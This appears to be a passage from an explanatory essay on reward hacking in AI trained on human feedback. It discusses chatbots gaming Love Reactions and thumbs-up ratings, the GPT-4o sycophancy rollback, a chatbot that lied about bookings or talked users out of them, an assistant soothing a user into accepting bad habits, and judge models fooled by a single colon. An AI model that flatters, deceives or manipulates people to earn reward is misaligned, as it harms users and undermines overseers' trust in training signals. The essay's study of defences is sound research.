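Later work found milder gaming in chatbots deployed to real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained partly to produce replies that would earn a "Love Reaction" from the user. Before this training, 0.72 per cent of replies contained the word "bye". The share rose to 2.0 per cent when the signal was given moderate weight in training and 2.8 per cent when it was given a lot of weight. The chatbot trained with the heavier weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

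The likely reason is that users had often given a Love Reaction to a friendly goodbye. They may have been reacting to the whole conversation, but the goodbye got the credit. Gaming made this credit assignment problem worse, because the chatbot could now produce goodbyes at any point in a conversation.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same pattern in thumbs-up data from another chatbot service. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. They often gave none for a useful clarifying question and waited until the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

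In a small study, these predictions agreed closely with the developers' main reward model about which chatbots were better, which made them look like a good reward. But training on them directly failed in an experiment, and the developers now use them only to help choose among answers the chatbot has already produced. A signal can therefore rank existing answers well and still be a poor target for training.

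The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the training data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

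OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post includes a test with only the thumbs reward removed. The ratings probably contributed, but the posts don't show how much. It is also unclear whether the signal was new. In the first post, OpenAI says it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, while in the second it describes them as an additional reward in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this update was the first to use such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

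Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off about it. But its other evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The user trial included thumbs ratings among its measures, so a model trained to earn more of them could pass by flattering the users.

### Brain signals that people cannot withhold

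Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of the company Zander Labs, hopes to replace occasional ratings with continuous brain signals. He works on passive brain–computer interfaces, which estimate a person's mental state from outside the skull without any effort from that person. In *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, Existential Hope's summary of a podcast interview, he calls this "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". Alignment here means making AI systems pursue goals compatible with people's.

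Continuous brain signals would have advantages over ratings if decoders were accurate enough. A user may rate one conversation in a hundred, and often only at the end. One brain reading per second would give 3,600 an hour, each close to the moment that caused it. This closer timing could reduce the confusion that led a chatbot to say goodbye so often. People would also find it harder to hide dislike in their brain signals than in their facial expressions.

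But people also can't easily protect an involuntary signal from manipulation. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is flattering them can refuse to press the thumbs-up button, but they can't easily stop their brain from responding to the flattery, and may not know that it did. More frequent readings would also let the policy learn faster which words or movements influence a particular person. Existential Hope's summary warns that social networks could similarly exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and says that regulation alone probably won't prevent it.

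Brain signals would also do little about convincing lies. In the booking conversations, a user who believed the flight was booked would probably be pleased, and an error-related potential (ErrP) couldn't reveal an error the user hadn't noticed. Zander's approach might measure what people feel at each moment more directly, but in Carroll and colleagues' terms, a learner trained to maximise such a signal is still rewarded for making people easier to please.

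The chatbot experiments used ratings, reactions that users clicked, or models that predicted them. None measured a heartbeat, a face or a brain response, so they don't show how easily a policy could learn to manipulate such a signal. In the closest example with a bodily signal, McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car hardly moved when a predicted pulse made up most of its reward, but it was exploiting the prediction rather than influencing a person.

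### Independent checks

Everitt and colleagues found that a learner can overcome corrupt rewards if it can get information about a state from somewhere else. Suppose a robot discovers that shower water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest reading. While it is in the shower, all its evidence indicates that showering is good. If it can ask someone in the kitchen, it gets an answer that the water hasn't affected.

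They proved that the learner can find every true reward if it can check each state either from a place known to be reliable or from more than 2q places, of which at most q give false information. If at most one place is unreliable, three are enough, because the two correct reports outnumber the false one. For the cup robot, a person in another room could look at the cups and report the cracked ones.

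Subtle harm is harder to check for. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried general instructions, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as examples of bad behaviour. The filters often reduced harm, but none was best in all settings. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

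Suppose that 20 of the highly rated conversations contain a lie about the booking and 5 contain an attempt to talk the user out of it. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the lies and 10 per cent of the attempts leaves 2 lies and 4.5 attempts on average. Much less harmful material remains for the next round of training, but the share of it that the filter can't easily detect has risen from 20 to 69 per cent.

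Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, the chatbot still behaved harmfully with users who rewarded such behaviour, though it scored better on standard tests. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. A check on the cup robot would similarly miss the problem if it used only trainers who never squeeze the handle to keep their balance.

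### Later judgements

Waiting before asking for a judgement gives people time to find out what the policy actually did. A user who rates an assistant at the airport will know that it never booked the flight, and a trainer who drinks from a cracked cup before giving a rating will notice the leak. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

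Asking people for their judgement later doesn't help if the system has changed them in the meantime. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied in the long run if it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and rates it highly. Asking Alice later increases the reward for this influence, because her original objection no longer counts. A designer could record what she wanted at the start and compare it with her later judgement, but would still have to decide which was right if they differed.

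### Limits on optimisation

Another defence is to optimise the signal less strongly. Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilisation, in which the learner picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the highest. Suppose there are 1,000 states and one has a false reward of 1. A learner that seeks the highest reward may settle in that state. Under the paper's assumptions, at least 32 states have a reward of about 0.97 or more, so a random choice from them lands on the state with the false reward about 3 per cent of the time.

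If q of S states are corrupt, the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

This is about 0.06 when 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1 per cent and 0.53 at 10 per cent. The protection therefore depends on false rewards being rare. It also requires many good states and a learner that can stay in the one it picks. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version, but say it is too demanding to use in practice. Ordinary random exploration doesn't give the same protection, because there can be many ways to reach a corrupt state, and the learner returns to it after each random move.

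Chatbot designers have used simpler limits. In the experiment with Love Reactions, the lower weight prevented the repeated goodbyes, although "bye" still became almost three times as common as before. Another limit is to use the signal to choose among finished answers, as *CharacterFlywheel* does, so that it can favour only answers the chatbot would have written anyway.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) deliberately introduced a flaw into a reward model by adding a bonus to the score of any answer that contained the word "absolutely". The bonus was only half a standard deviation of the usual scores, but within 100 training steps the models were using the word in almost every answer. Models that reasoned before answering learned to do this sooner. The experiment involved no people, but a trainer who over-rewards one particular gesture could have the same effect.

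The models that stand in for people can also have odd weaknesses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes earlier studies in which adding a single colon could make a language model acting as a judge give a high score, however bad the answer was. It also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that true quality falls predictably once training takes a policy too far from where it began. Stopping training early is therefore sensible, but a designer needs a measure of quality other than the model's score to know when to stop.

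### Several signals and several people

Combining signals works well if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a robot receives a squeeze, a facial expression and a spoken rating, each independently wrong 20 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³).

Training can undo this advantage because the policy gets the most reward in situations where two or more signals are wrong together, so it learns to return to them. For example, a loud, fast movement could win the vote by itself if it makes the trainer grip the handle and laugh nervously. OpenAI also used several reward signals for GPT-4o, and it said the problem arose because the new ones weakened the signal that had opposed flattery. A designer who wants one signal to act as a brake could let it reject an action outright, so that praise from the others can't outweigh it.

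Three signals from one person also depend on the same beliefs. If the robot has hidden the crack in the cup, the trainer will sincerely squeeze the handle, smile and give a good rating. Judgements from other people help more. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are usually harder to target than users, because the chatbot has no information about who will rate its answers. It can't adapt to one rater's weaknesses, though it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

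The cup robot's designer could use this by recording the handovers and having a stranger grade them the next day. The robot would lose some information about the trainer's preferences that live reactions provide, such as how hard they like the cup pushed into their hand. A headset that measures the trainer's brain activity can pick up such preferences, but the robot can always influence the person wearing it.
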